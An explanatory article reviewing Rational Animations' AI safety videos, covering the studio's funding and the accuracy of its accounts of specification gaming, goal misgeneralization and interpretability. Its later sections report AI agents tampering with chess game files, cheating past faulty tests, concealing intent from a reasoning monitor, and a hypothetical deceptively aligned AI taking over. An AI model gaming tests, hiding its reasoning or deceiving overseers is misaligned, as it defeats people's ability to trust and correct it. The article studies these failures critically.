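# Rational Animations' explainer videos on AI alignment problems and the "Most Important Century"

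## Who makes the videos, and where do the scripts come from?

Rational Animations is a nonprofit studio that makes animated YouTube videos, many of them about AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini started the studio in February 2021. Robert Miles, who has had his own YouTube channel about AI safety for about a decade, narrates the videos.

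Four of the videos cover ideas that are very common in the field. One from July 2022 presents an argument by the philanthropist and writer Holden Karnofsky that AI could make this the most important century in history. One from December 2023 covers AI systems that satisfy the wording of an objective but miss its point. A June 2024 video describes what researchers find when they look inside a neural network, and a January 2025 video covers systems that learn the wrong goal even though the objective was right. The studio has published the scripts, so anyone can compare them with the papers and essays they draw on.

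### Networks, training and reward

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The perceptron is an early version of this unit. Ascani built one in the video game Minecraft at 17, and the video of it was on the channel years before Rational Animations existed.

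One neuron can't do much. Large networks have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than chosen by programmers. The weights start out random, the network produces an answer, and a formula measures the error. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. The standard method, gradient descent, changes each weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. After a great many steps, the network may be good at its task, though nobody has written down how it does it.

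Some systems take actions, such as playing a game or steering a robot, instead of giving answers. During training, a reward function usually scores them. This is a rule that assigns numbers to behaviour, which might be 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule has to use something a computer can check, but computers often can't check what people want. Someone who wants a tidy room may have to reward having few objects on the floor instead.

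Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is a problem because training only raises a score, and engineers cannot simply read a goal from the resulting weights.

### From two people to about forty

Ascani, who posts on internet forums as "Writer", announced the channel there on 30 May 2021 in *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021). He described a long-term mission of spreading ideas about rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. AI was not yet the focus. Ascani wrote the scripts, narrated the first videos and did everything else except the animation. An April 2021 grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for equipment, six months of the animator's salary and a new narrator.

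Some readers of the announcement were uneasy, including michaelchen, who found the reasoning in an early video thin and asked whether anyone reviewed the scripts before production. The advice was to get honest feedback from people both inside and outside the rationality and effective altruism communities, because a bad first message to the general public is hard to take back.

The studio grew quickly, but its writing staff grew more slowly than its animation team. In an undated hiring post, Rational Animations reported having two consistently active writers, of whom only Ascani was working on AI safety scripts. Other writers, including Arthur Frost and Allen Liu, have since taken on much of that work. By April 2025 the channel described itself as a remote team of about 40 artists, writers and "tech dorks", according to vidIQ (2025), which tracks YouTube statistics. The studio has also begun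 taking commissions, including turning research into explainers for paying clients.

The US tax authority granted Rational Animations tax-exempt status in October 2024. The founders admit that its governance has lagged behind its size. When Ascani put out a call for new board members, the board consisted of Ascani, Biancini and Kristy Steffens, all employees. Ascani and Biancini have been a couple since 2016. The studio wanted at least two independent directors, mainly so that someone without a conflict of interest could decide on matters such as staff pay. The unpaid role takes 10 to 30 hours a year and covers strategy, key policies and the studio's performance. The listed duties don't include checking scripts, so even a fully independent board would not provide outside editorial review.

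The channel had 351,000 subscribers in April 2025. When Ascani wrote that call, it had 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* lists the newest count, from around August 2026, as 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views. Short clips account for 27% of those views.

### Essays, papers and a campaign

Some scripts are adapted from other people's essays. "That Alien Message" is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In the story, a world of very clever people discovers that slow, dim aliens are running their universe as a simulation. The people, who represent AI, work for a million years and eventually break out. The aliens, who represent humanity, experience that time as about three hours. Frost substantially rewrote the text for animation, and Yudkowsky reviewed the result.

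This kind of review protects the author from distortion but doesn't do much to help viewers judge whether the author is right. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum enjoyed the story but thought it was a bad analogy, because its heroes have a whole universe of computing power and physical experiments, while an AI has whatever computers its makers provide. Another agreed that the analogy was poor but defended the story as a way to get a feel for why a misaligned AI far smarter than people would be dangerous. Their disagreement is about Yudkowsky's original story, so his approval of the script doesn't help settle it.

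Explainers based on research papers, such as the January 2025 video on wrongly learned goals, have no single author who could approve them. For that video, the studio's writers combined a comparison with human evolution, a published experiment on a video-game agent and a hypothetical future system, and chose the order and emphasis themselves. The public script still contains a line from their working notes, an instruction to "chain the intuition into a concrete ML scenario".

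Rational Animations printed an apology above that script. The studio had made eight videos in 2024, four of them on technical AI safety, and had wanted to make more of that kind. Two of the four were mainly stories, and the other two dealt with older papers. The studio had planned to mix established topics with new research, but slow production had left the mix weighted towards older material. It promised to reorganise its production to make more videos on the same budget and keep closer to current work.

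It seems to have done so, at least in part. Later videos from Rational Animations include one on Anthropic's "sleeper agents" (models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt), one on how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, and one on an economic model of how fast AI could take over mental work.

"What if AI just keeps getting smarter?", released in May 2025, was a different kind of production, made with ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. *RA x ControlAI video* (Writer, 2025) credits the script to Frost and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, who adapted it from *The Compendium*, an online text on the same risk, with several rounds of comments from ControlAI. ControlAI also helped pay for the video, and the narration thanks the group for the support that made it possible. The video ends by sending viewers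 to ControlAI's website to "join the movement", so the group stood to gain from the ending.

A member of the team that runs LessWrong, a forum for the rationality community where the studio posts its scripts, liked the video but objected to that ending. The commenter argued that general advice on what people can do about AI risk would have aged better and been less likely to betray viewers' trust. Ascani, posting as Writer, agreed that a general ending would have aged better, and asked whether the worry was about ControlAI or would apply to any organisation. The commenter said both, and feared that viewers would go on to ControlAI's other material and find campaigns against deepfakes whose real, undisclosed purpose was to slow AI down. The commenter offered no documents for this accusation in the exchange. Even if it is wrong, the studio vouches for things it does not control when a video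 directs viewers to an organisation.

The same discussion is the best available source on how the studio checks its work. Writer reported that scripts and storyboards go through multiple rounds of feedback and that the team tries hard to keep everything true and not misleading. Writer was responding to a discussion of a mathematical error in the ControlAI video, which Ascani acknowledged as an honest mistake. Another reader had questioned the narrator's claim that the founders of every top AI company have spoken out about the risk of extinction, because the reader knew of no such statement from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ascani answered that the team wrote the line before DeepSeek counted as a top lab and failed to update it.

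The studio's reviewers and ControlAI's missed both errors, which make the case for alarm look slightly stronger than it is. Two errors are too few to prove a bias, but one would expect errors that favor a conclusion to survive when most of the people reading the drafts already agree with it.

### Who pays, and for what

Grants have paid for most of the work, and YouTube advertising covers very little. OutlierKit's rough automated estimate of the channel's revenue is $70 to $228 a month, which would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for advertising to matter to a studio of this size.

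The largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has supported much of the AI safety field. It first made two grants totalling $285,000, which it described as part of an effort to enlarge the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks. In May 2023 it made a grant of $1,000,000, and on the page for that grant it dates its first support to November 2021.

Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, were senior staff at Open Philanthropy when they worked on the script of the July 2022 video. The studio was already receiving Open Philanthropy's money when it animated their ideas. The grant descriptions mention general animation costs but no particular video, and the studio might well have chosen Karnofsky's essays anyway. Still, the video is not an outsider's assessment of Karnofsky's argument.

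The size of the 2024 grant is less clear. Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations Video Animation Costs* lists €2,740,000 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists exactly half that in *Rational Animations* (2024), €1,370,000 or about $1.5 million. Even with the smaller figure, Open Philanthropy's grants total about $2.8 million.

What did the money buy? Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels with a single formula:

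quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided the result by the channel's cost. Qa is the value of the audience. It equals 1 for a random sample of humanity and rises if viewers are influential or at a turning point in their careers. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well an important point comes across. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, and a channel scores 1/X if the evaluator would trade X minutes of it for one minute of Miles's videos. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator would like people to hear.

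One ranking of channels assumed that viewers watch, on average, 33% of a Rational Animations video. It first put the studio's costs at roughly $3.5 million, based on public grants. The studio then reported that the true total was $4,395,132, which lowered its score by about a fifth. Rational Animations came eighth, although it had more views than any other channel on the list.

Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos himself and was unhappy with his own score, thought this placing odd for a channel with such high production quality. He pointed to the audience weights, which were 4 for Rational Animations and 12 for Miles. Abramovitch had asked around 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Trazzi attributed this to Miles having started earliest and showing his face on screen, which reveals little about who else is watching. Abramovitch conceded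 that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety circles, but he attributed the low rank to cost. The studio had spent more than all the other channels combined, and it also came eighth on unweighted viewer minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch has the stronger argument about the unweighted ranking. Trazzi's complaint still matters for the weighted ranking, because the factors are multiplied together. An audience weight of 12 would triple the studio's score.

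A deeper problem is that the formula measures viewing time rather than learning. A viewer who sits through a video and misunderstands it adds as many minutes as one who follows every step. Qf is meant to correct for this, but Abramovitch set it by watching the videos himself, without testing any viewers, and no factor accounts for whether the content is true. A commenter, lucia, made the related point that the calculation measures consumption but leaves out any change in the world.

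Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting what viewers do after watching. His main example was a small channel, Siliconversations, whose video urging people to email their political representatives led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. The ControlAI video had 1.4 million views, and Trazzi believed, from conversations with people at ControlAI and Rational Animations, that it had produced far fewer emails. That would be less than one per 700 views. The comparison is a little unfair, since Siliconversations devoted its entire video to the email, while Rational Animations spent most of its running time on the argument. Counting emails also measures only whether a video moved people to act, not whether they understood the argument.

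## How do the videos explain AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, and are they right?

The December 2023 video begins with a scenario in which a fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building and you own an "outcome pump", a device that changes how likely events are. You ask it to get her as far from the building as possible. The pump does this by making the building explode, which flings her body away.

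The story comes from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023) is an animated version of it that came out in September of that year. In the essay, the pump keeps resetting time until it gets a result it can accept. The user chooses a reset probability for each outcome, and this changes the odds:

new chance ∝ ordinary chance × (1 − reset probability)

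If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100. For the mother, the reset probability falls as she gets further from the building, so an explosion that throws her far away makes a reset unlikely. Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the wisher values, since nobody can predict which value the pump will violate next.

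The narrator tells viewers to think of AI agents as less powerful outcome pumps. The comparison illustrates well how a literal objective can go wrong. However, the pump can find any physically possible future, while a learning agent can only learn from what it happens to try, and this difference matters in the video's first experiment.

### The flipped block

Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. In the video's account, they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, as long as the arm wasn't touching the block. Suppose that each block has height h and the table is at height zero:

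| Position of the red block | Height of its bottom face | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 | 0 |
| On top of the blue block | h | h |
| Upside down on the table | h | h |

Stacking and flipping score the same, and flipping is much easier. The arm learned to flip the block.

This follows *Specification gaming* (2020), an article in which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues set out the problem for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They suggest a better rule, which also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

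The original experiment was more complicated. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) first gave the arm a reward of 1 for stacking the bricks and 0 for anything else. The arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They then added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it. The arm flipped the brick because one version of the lifting reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. This was one of several mistakes they found while designing the rewards. Their final system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

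So the narrator's suggestion that the researchers took a high bottom face as proof of stacking seems to be a simplification that DeepMind's article had already made. The researchers could define stacking, and they later got the arm to learn from the plain 0-or-1 rule by starting attempts partway through successful runs. Their difficulty was getting an agent to learn from the right rule, whereas the outcome pump's owner can't write down the right rule at all.

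Krakovna and colleagues call this source of error reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles hitting the same ones. One remedy is to reward only net progress, so that a boat returning to the same place gains nothing overall.

The narrator's broader warning that mistakes in the objective matter more as agents become more capable is better supported than the video's example. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected about 60 cases, point out that a better learning algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

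### The hand in front of the ball

Having people judge the behaviour themselves does not always avoid the problem. In the video's example, the judges approved of a simulated hand that appeared to grasp a ball but was really between the ball and the camera.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains the method. The agent starts by acting at random. A person looks at two short clips and chooses the better one, and the system fits a reward function to many such choices. A common way to do this assumes that:

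P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the fitted function assigns to the two clips. Training then pushes the agent towards behaviour that this function rewards highly, while the person keeps comparing new clips. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

The fitted function can misrepresent the person's judgement, and that judgement can itself be wrong. In the ball example, people misjudged depth in a flat image, so the narrator is right that human feedback is also a proxy. The video doesn't mention that the researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

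The narrator also says that the agent "learned to fool the humans". OpenAI and DeepMind used similar language, and the evaluators were indeed fooled. But the training didn't require the agent to have any idea of a human, a camera or a false belief. If a random movement put the hand in the right place, people preferred the clip, and training made that movement more common. The hand's behavior is not evidence that the agent planned a deception, though a viewer might imagine that it did.

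The channel's July 2025 video covers a harder case, where the evaluators know less than the model. In a "sandwiching" test, the model knows more about a subject than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check the result. Researchers can use this test to try out methods of supervision before models know more than everyone. A good result wouldn't show what happens when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors.

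### Don't language models understand the wish?

Both robot experiments date from 2017. By the time the video came out, anyone could ask a chatbot whether blowing up a building was a good way to rescue someone. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should change people's minds about part of the alignment problem.

Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. A similar model might soon be about as reliable as an ordinary person at judging whether an outcome was good. Developers could then use its answers as the description of human values that Yudkowsky's wisher lacked. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

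Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in May 2024 saying that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get an AI to *want* something that complicated, and that the essay was never about what an AI could understand. Barnett had already accepted this distinction, but argued that Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, used to describe specifying the right values as a hard problem in its own right. Barnett cited MIRI's talks and papers from 2016 and 2017 as evidence.

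Barnett seems to have a point about the history, and the exploding building is a poor illustration of how a modern chatbot responds to a plain request. But if developers trained a powerful agent to win a chatbot's approval, that approval would be another proxy. The people watching the robot hand presumably had ordinary human values, and they still chose the wrong clips.

### Are these five names for the same thing?

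The narrator lists specification gaming, reward misspecification, reward hacking, outer misalignment and Goodhart's law as names for one phenomenon. The terms overlap but aren't synonyms. Reward misspecification is a mistake in the reward, while specification gaming is behaviour that exploits the mistake. Outer misalignment is a gap between what the designers want and the objective they use. Goodhart's law is the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target, which applies to school exams as well as robots. People now often use "reward hacking" to mean coding agents exploiting flaws in an automated check.

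Grouping these failures together does little harm in a short introduction, but it makes the January 2025 video harder to follow, because that video is about agents that go wrong even when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give a useful test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that exploits a bad reward function gets a high score, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal gets a low score in a new situation.

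### Evolution as a training process

Rational Animations uses human evolution to introduce goal misgeneralization. Evolution selected genes for reproductive success, and our ancestors' appetites for sex and for sweet and fatty food helped them leave descendants. People still have these appetites, but now also have contraception and ice cream. The narrator calls humans an example of goal misgeneralization and says this sort of thing happens all the time with AI.

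Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The essay is mainly about the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI capabilities will suddenly jump ahead while alignment methods fail, but it also covers human appetites. Pope argues that each person's brain learns afresh throughout life, so ancient and modern people are different "training runs" of a similar system, rather than the same Stone Age brain released into a city. It therefore isn't surprising that they behave differently.

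Pope also thinks that evolution was a very odd kind of training. If a brain updates twice a second, it updates about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genes. When the person dies, what they learned is lost, except for what culture passes on. AI developers don't train their systems this way. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps.

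Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that sceptics don't usually throw out evidence just because its mechanism doesn't carry over directly to AI. Someone replied in Pope's defence that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes. Other defenders of the evolution analogy care only about the outcome, which is that people in a new environment don't act as if evolution had shaped them for it.

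The video's version is defensible if we treat the genes as what evolution trained. However, genes build a learner, while gradient descent directly sets the weights that produce an AI's behaviour. The comparison is a reasonable illustration of how a goal and its proxy can diverge, but it provides little evidence of how often this will happen to AI systems. Experiments provide much better evidence of this.

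### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin earned the agent 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward was exactly right. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

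The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The video uses this result to separate an agent's capabilities from its goal, which gives four possibilities:

| | The goal carries over | The goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities carry over** | The agent avoids obstacles and gets the coin | The agent avoids obstacles but doesn't aim for the coin: goal misgeneralization |
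| **Capabilities do not carry over** | The agent aims for the coin but can't get past the obstacles | The agent neither avoids obstacles nor aims for the coin |

Clips of missed coins can make misses look more common than they are, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought this small difference might come only from avoiding monsters, lava and places where an agent gets stuck.

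When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more random placement helped further. The narrator mentions that researchers moved the coins around, but not how small a change made a large difference. A similar change was less effective in a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese. That agent kept using the top right corner as its guide until the training levels spread the cheese over a fairly large area.

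The narrator makes the more important point that someone has to notice a problem before they can add examples to correct it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) agree in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this is a central difficulty. Developers can't vary everything that might change after training.

The narrator says the agent learned to go right. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, say it learned to reach the end of the level, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it the same way. Both descriptions fit the agent's behavior on an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so "go right" is the better description of their agent. However, the part of the system that estimated future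 reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so different parts of the system had learned different wrong targets.

### What counts as the wrong goal?

The video defines goal misgeneralization as capabilities carrying over to a new situation while goals do not. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition requires the system's behaviour in the new situation to fit some unintended goal and not the intended one. The system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal, by which they mean that it could learn to do so with a little extra training or a better prompt. The video omits this last condition, which excludes systems that can't do the task.

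Shah and colleagues also don't assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything. Under their definition, behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The narrator asks a harder question, which is what an agent is "actually trying" to do. The agent that aims for the coin but can't get past the obstacles doesn't perform the coin task well, so the definition gives no grounds for saying that it has the coin as its goal.

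The narrator says that subtle differences between training and deployment cause the misalignment, but it would be more accurate to say that they expose it. If two sets of weights pursue different goals but both do well on the training data, training could produce either one. The difference only shows up when the two goals conflict.

The video is right that competence can make this kind of failure worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its rewards, and did worse than it would have by moving at random.

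Another of their examples is harder to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. The model may have learned to give informative answers and wrongly done so here. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this answer too. In that case, the problem was the feedback.

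### Behaving well until it matters

The last part of the January 2025 video is about a future AI more intelligent than any human. Rational Animations asks viewers to assume that scientists have found a reward that captures what people truly want. One possible system learns the intended goal. Another realises, before it has fully learned that goal, that the scientists will penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well during training and overthrows humanity afterwards. This is called deceptive alignment. Knowing that training is over could be enough of a distribution shift to trigger the takeover.

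Shah and colleagues present nearly the same pair of systems. The argument is sound, because two systems that behave identically in training get the same training score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. But this doesn't show that the deceptive system is likely. Shah and colleagues say that depends on which solutions the training method tends to favour, and they call for research on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

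CoinRun is also weak evidence about deception, because an agent can learn to run to the right without knowing anything about its training, while a deceptive agent has to understand its situation and plan around it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers it possible that GPT-4's good behaviour is fake, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised well. Observing more good behaviour can't completely settle this, although looking inside a model might help. Anthropic's sleeper-agent study, which the channel covered in August 2025, found that safety training can fail to remove hidden bad behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model. It did not show that such behaviour would arise by itself.

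### Newer models that cheat

Since then, language models have provided better examples than robot arms. In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, asked several models to win against a powerful chess engine. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, tampered with the game's files instead of trying to outplay the engine. They worked out this loophole during the task itself, whereas the robot arm discovered the flipped block only after a great deal of trial and error.

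*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in groups of AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but their instructions forbade cheating to pass it. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

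A single sentence could also greatly increase cheating. Among agents working alone who read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had no such sentence and an empty record. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw them then cheated too.

Vaid also describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that resembles the robot hand example. They used a monitor to read coding agents' written reasoning and made its verdict part of the training reward, which turned the monitor's approval into another proxy. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed that they intended to.

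These results favour Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Barnett, because the agents had clear instructions and could follow them but often didn't. They don't show that every capable model will do this, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The effect on later work also varied. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, but in Vaid's large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it isn't clear how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

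## What do the videos say about the inside of neural networks?

Good behaviour in training can't show whether a system has the intended goal or is hiding a different one, so researchers would like to look inside it. The June 2024 video introduces mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal parts to work out what algorithms it has learned. Frost based the script mainly on the "Circuits" series in the online journal Distill and on an earlier Distill article about visualising neurons.

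The video describes InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories such as "sandal" and "saxophone". More than 100 of the categories are kinds of dog, which helps explain why so many of the network's neurons respond to parts of dogs.

### How a filter finds an edge

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It slides small grids of weights, or filters, across a picture. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the results. The narrator describes a filter with positive weights at the top and negative weights at the bottom, but gives no numbers. Here is a 3-by-3 version, applied to three small patches of a picture in which 9 is bright and 1 is dark:

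| | Filter weights | Bright above dark | Evenly bright | Bright left of dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 1 |
| Middle row | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 1 |
| Bottom row | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 1 |
| Result | | 27 − 3 = 24 | 27 − 27 = 0 | 19 − 19 = 0 |

Only the horizontal edge gets a high result. An edge with the dark side on top gives −24. The network then adds a constant, which is zero here, and turns negative results into zero. If a picture has three bright rows above three dark ones, sliding the filter from top to bottom gives 0, 24, 24, 0. The results form a new grid, called a channel, which maps where that kind of edge occurs.

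The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, and so on through the network. The script explains this accurately but omits that a filter in a later layer has a separate grid of weights for each channel in the layer below. Researchers can look at one of these grids to see where one feature makes another more or less active.

### Two ways to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and see which ones activate the neuron most. For the neuron in the video, those are all photographs of dogs. But that doesn't show which part of each photograph the neuron responds to.

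The other method creates a picture by starting with random pixels and repeatedly changing each pixel x to x + η·∂a/∂x, where a is the neuron's activation and η is the step size. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

On its own, this method produces an image that looks like static. The narrator says we don't know why it takes that particular form, but *Feature Visualization* (2017), one of the script's two main sources, partly explains it. Some layers shrink the grid by skipping positions or combining neighbouring values. This gives some pixels more influence on the neuron than others, in a checkerboard pattern that the optimisation exaggerates.

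Researchers get clearer pictures by randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the image before each step. A dog still looks like a dog after a small shift, but the static loses its effect. They can also build the image from smooth waves instead of separate pixels and remove the usual correlations between its colours. The narrator credits this last technique to the original Circuits work, although the 2017 article had already described it.

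Researchers can constrain the pictures more strongly by using a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This can make the pictures very realistic, but then it's hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which come from the second model.

The optimised picture in the video shows a snout inside another snout, so the narrator suggests that the supposed dog detector really detects snouts. Even this could be wrong. *Feature Visualization* describes another neuron whose optimised picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon. The narrator is sensibly cautious and compares the work to natural science, in which confidence comes from repeated tests.

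### From curves to circles and cars

The best-understood neurons in the video detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the Circuits series, gives seven kinds of evidence that they detect curves. Besides using the two methods above, the researchers drew artificial curves, rotated photographs, read the weights, checked how later neurons used the results and built a replacement by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compared hand-built curve neurons with the learned ones and found similar responses across a range of sizes and angles.

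A circle detector in the next layer combines these curves. It has positive weights for a top-left arc in the top left of its window and negative weights for the same arc in the bottom right. It treats the other arcs in the same way, so it responds when the arcs together are positioned to form a circle.

The car detector works similarly, with windows at the top, wheels at the bottom and a car body in the middle. The network also has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other's pathways before feeding into a neuron that responds to both. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network could have simply detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

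The script follows *Zoom In* closely, with some slips. The narrator says researchers can read a "pixel-by-pixel" curve detector from the weights, but these neurons mostly combine simpler curve and line detectors from earlier layers. The narrator also says the curve detectors cover every possible orientation. *Zoom In* makes almost the same claim, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve features that filled gaps between the known ones. That study came out the same month as the video, so Frost could hardly have used it.

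The script dates the original collection of articles to May 2020, but *Zoom In* came out in March 2020 and *Curve Circuits* in January 2021. None of these mistakes would seriously mislead a viewer about how the network works.

### The neuron for cats, foxes and cars

The narrator then warns that these methods may not reveal everything a neuron does. One channel responds to cat faces, fox faces and cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make a network much harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them could represent 25 different connections.

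The narrator says we don't know why cats and cars would share a neuron, but that it may help if the two rarely appear in the same picture. The video leaves out a fuller explanation from Olah and colleagues. They found that the layer after the car detector had no neuron just for cars. Instead, the car signal seemed to be spread over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They called this superposition and thought it let the network store more features than it had neurons.

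A small example shows how this could work. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features, and that activations can be negative. Each feature gets its own pair of activations:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), saxophone = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. A picture of a car scores about 1 for car and −0.5 for both cat and saxophone, and the negative scores become zero. But if a cat and a car appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and the car each score only about 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely appear together.

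Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, now thinks its evidence for superposition was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that no later neuron reads the car signal back out of the dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. *Zoom In* had denied that the neuron responded to something cats and cars have in common.

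Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing later layers on its design and on weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size. If Cammarata is right, "we don't know" was a better answer than the explanation the video left out.

### Are language models any easier to read?

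The video mentions an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to interpret all the neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, but doesn't give the result. Cammarata, who started that project, reports that it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of these halves have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

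These numbers depend a lot on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that has the same output for unrelated inputs. It adds the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about the writer of the Gospel of John. When they looked at outputs, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

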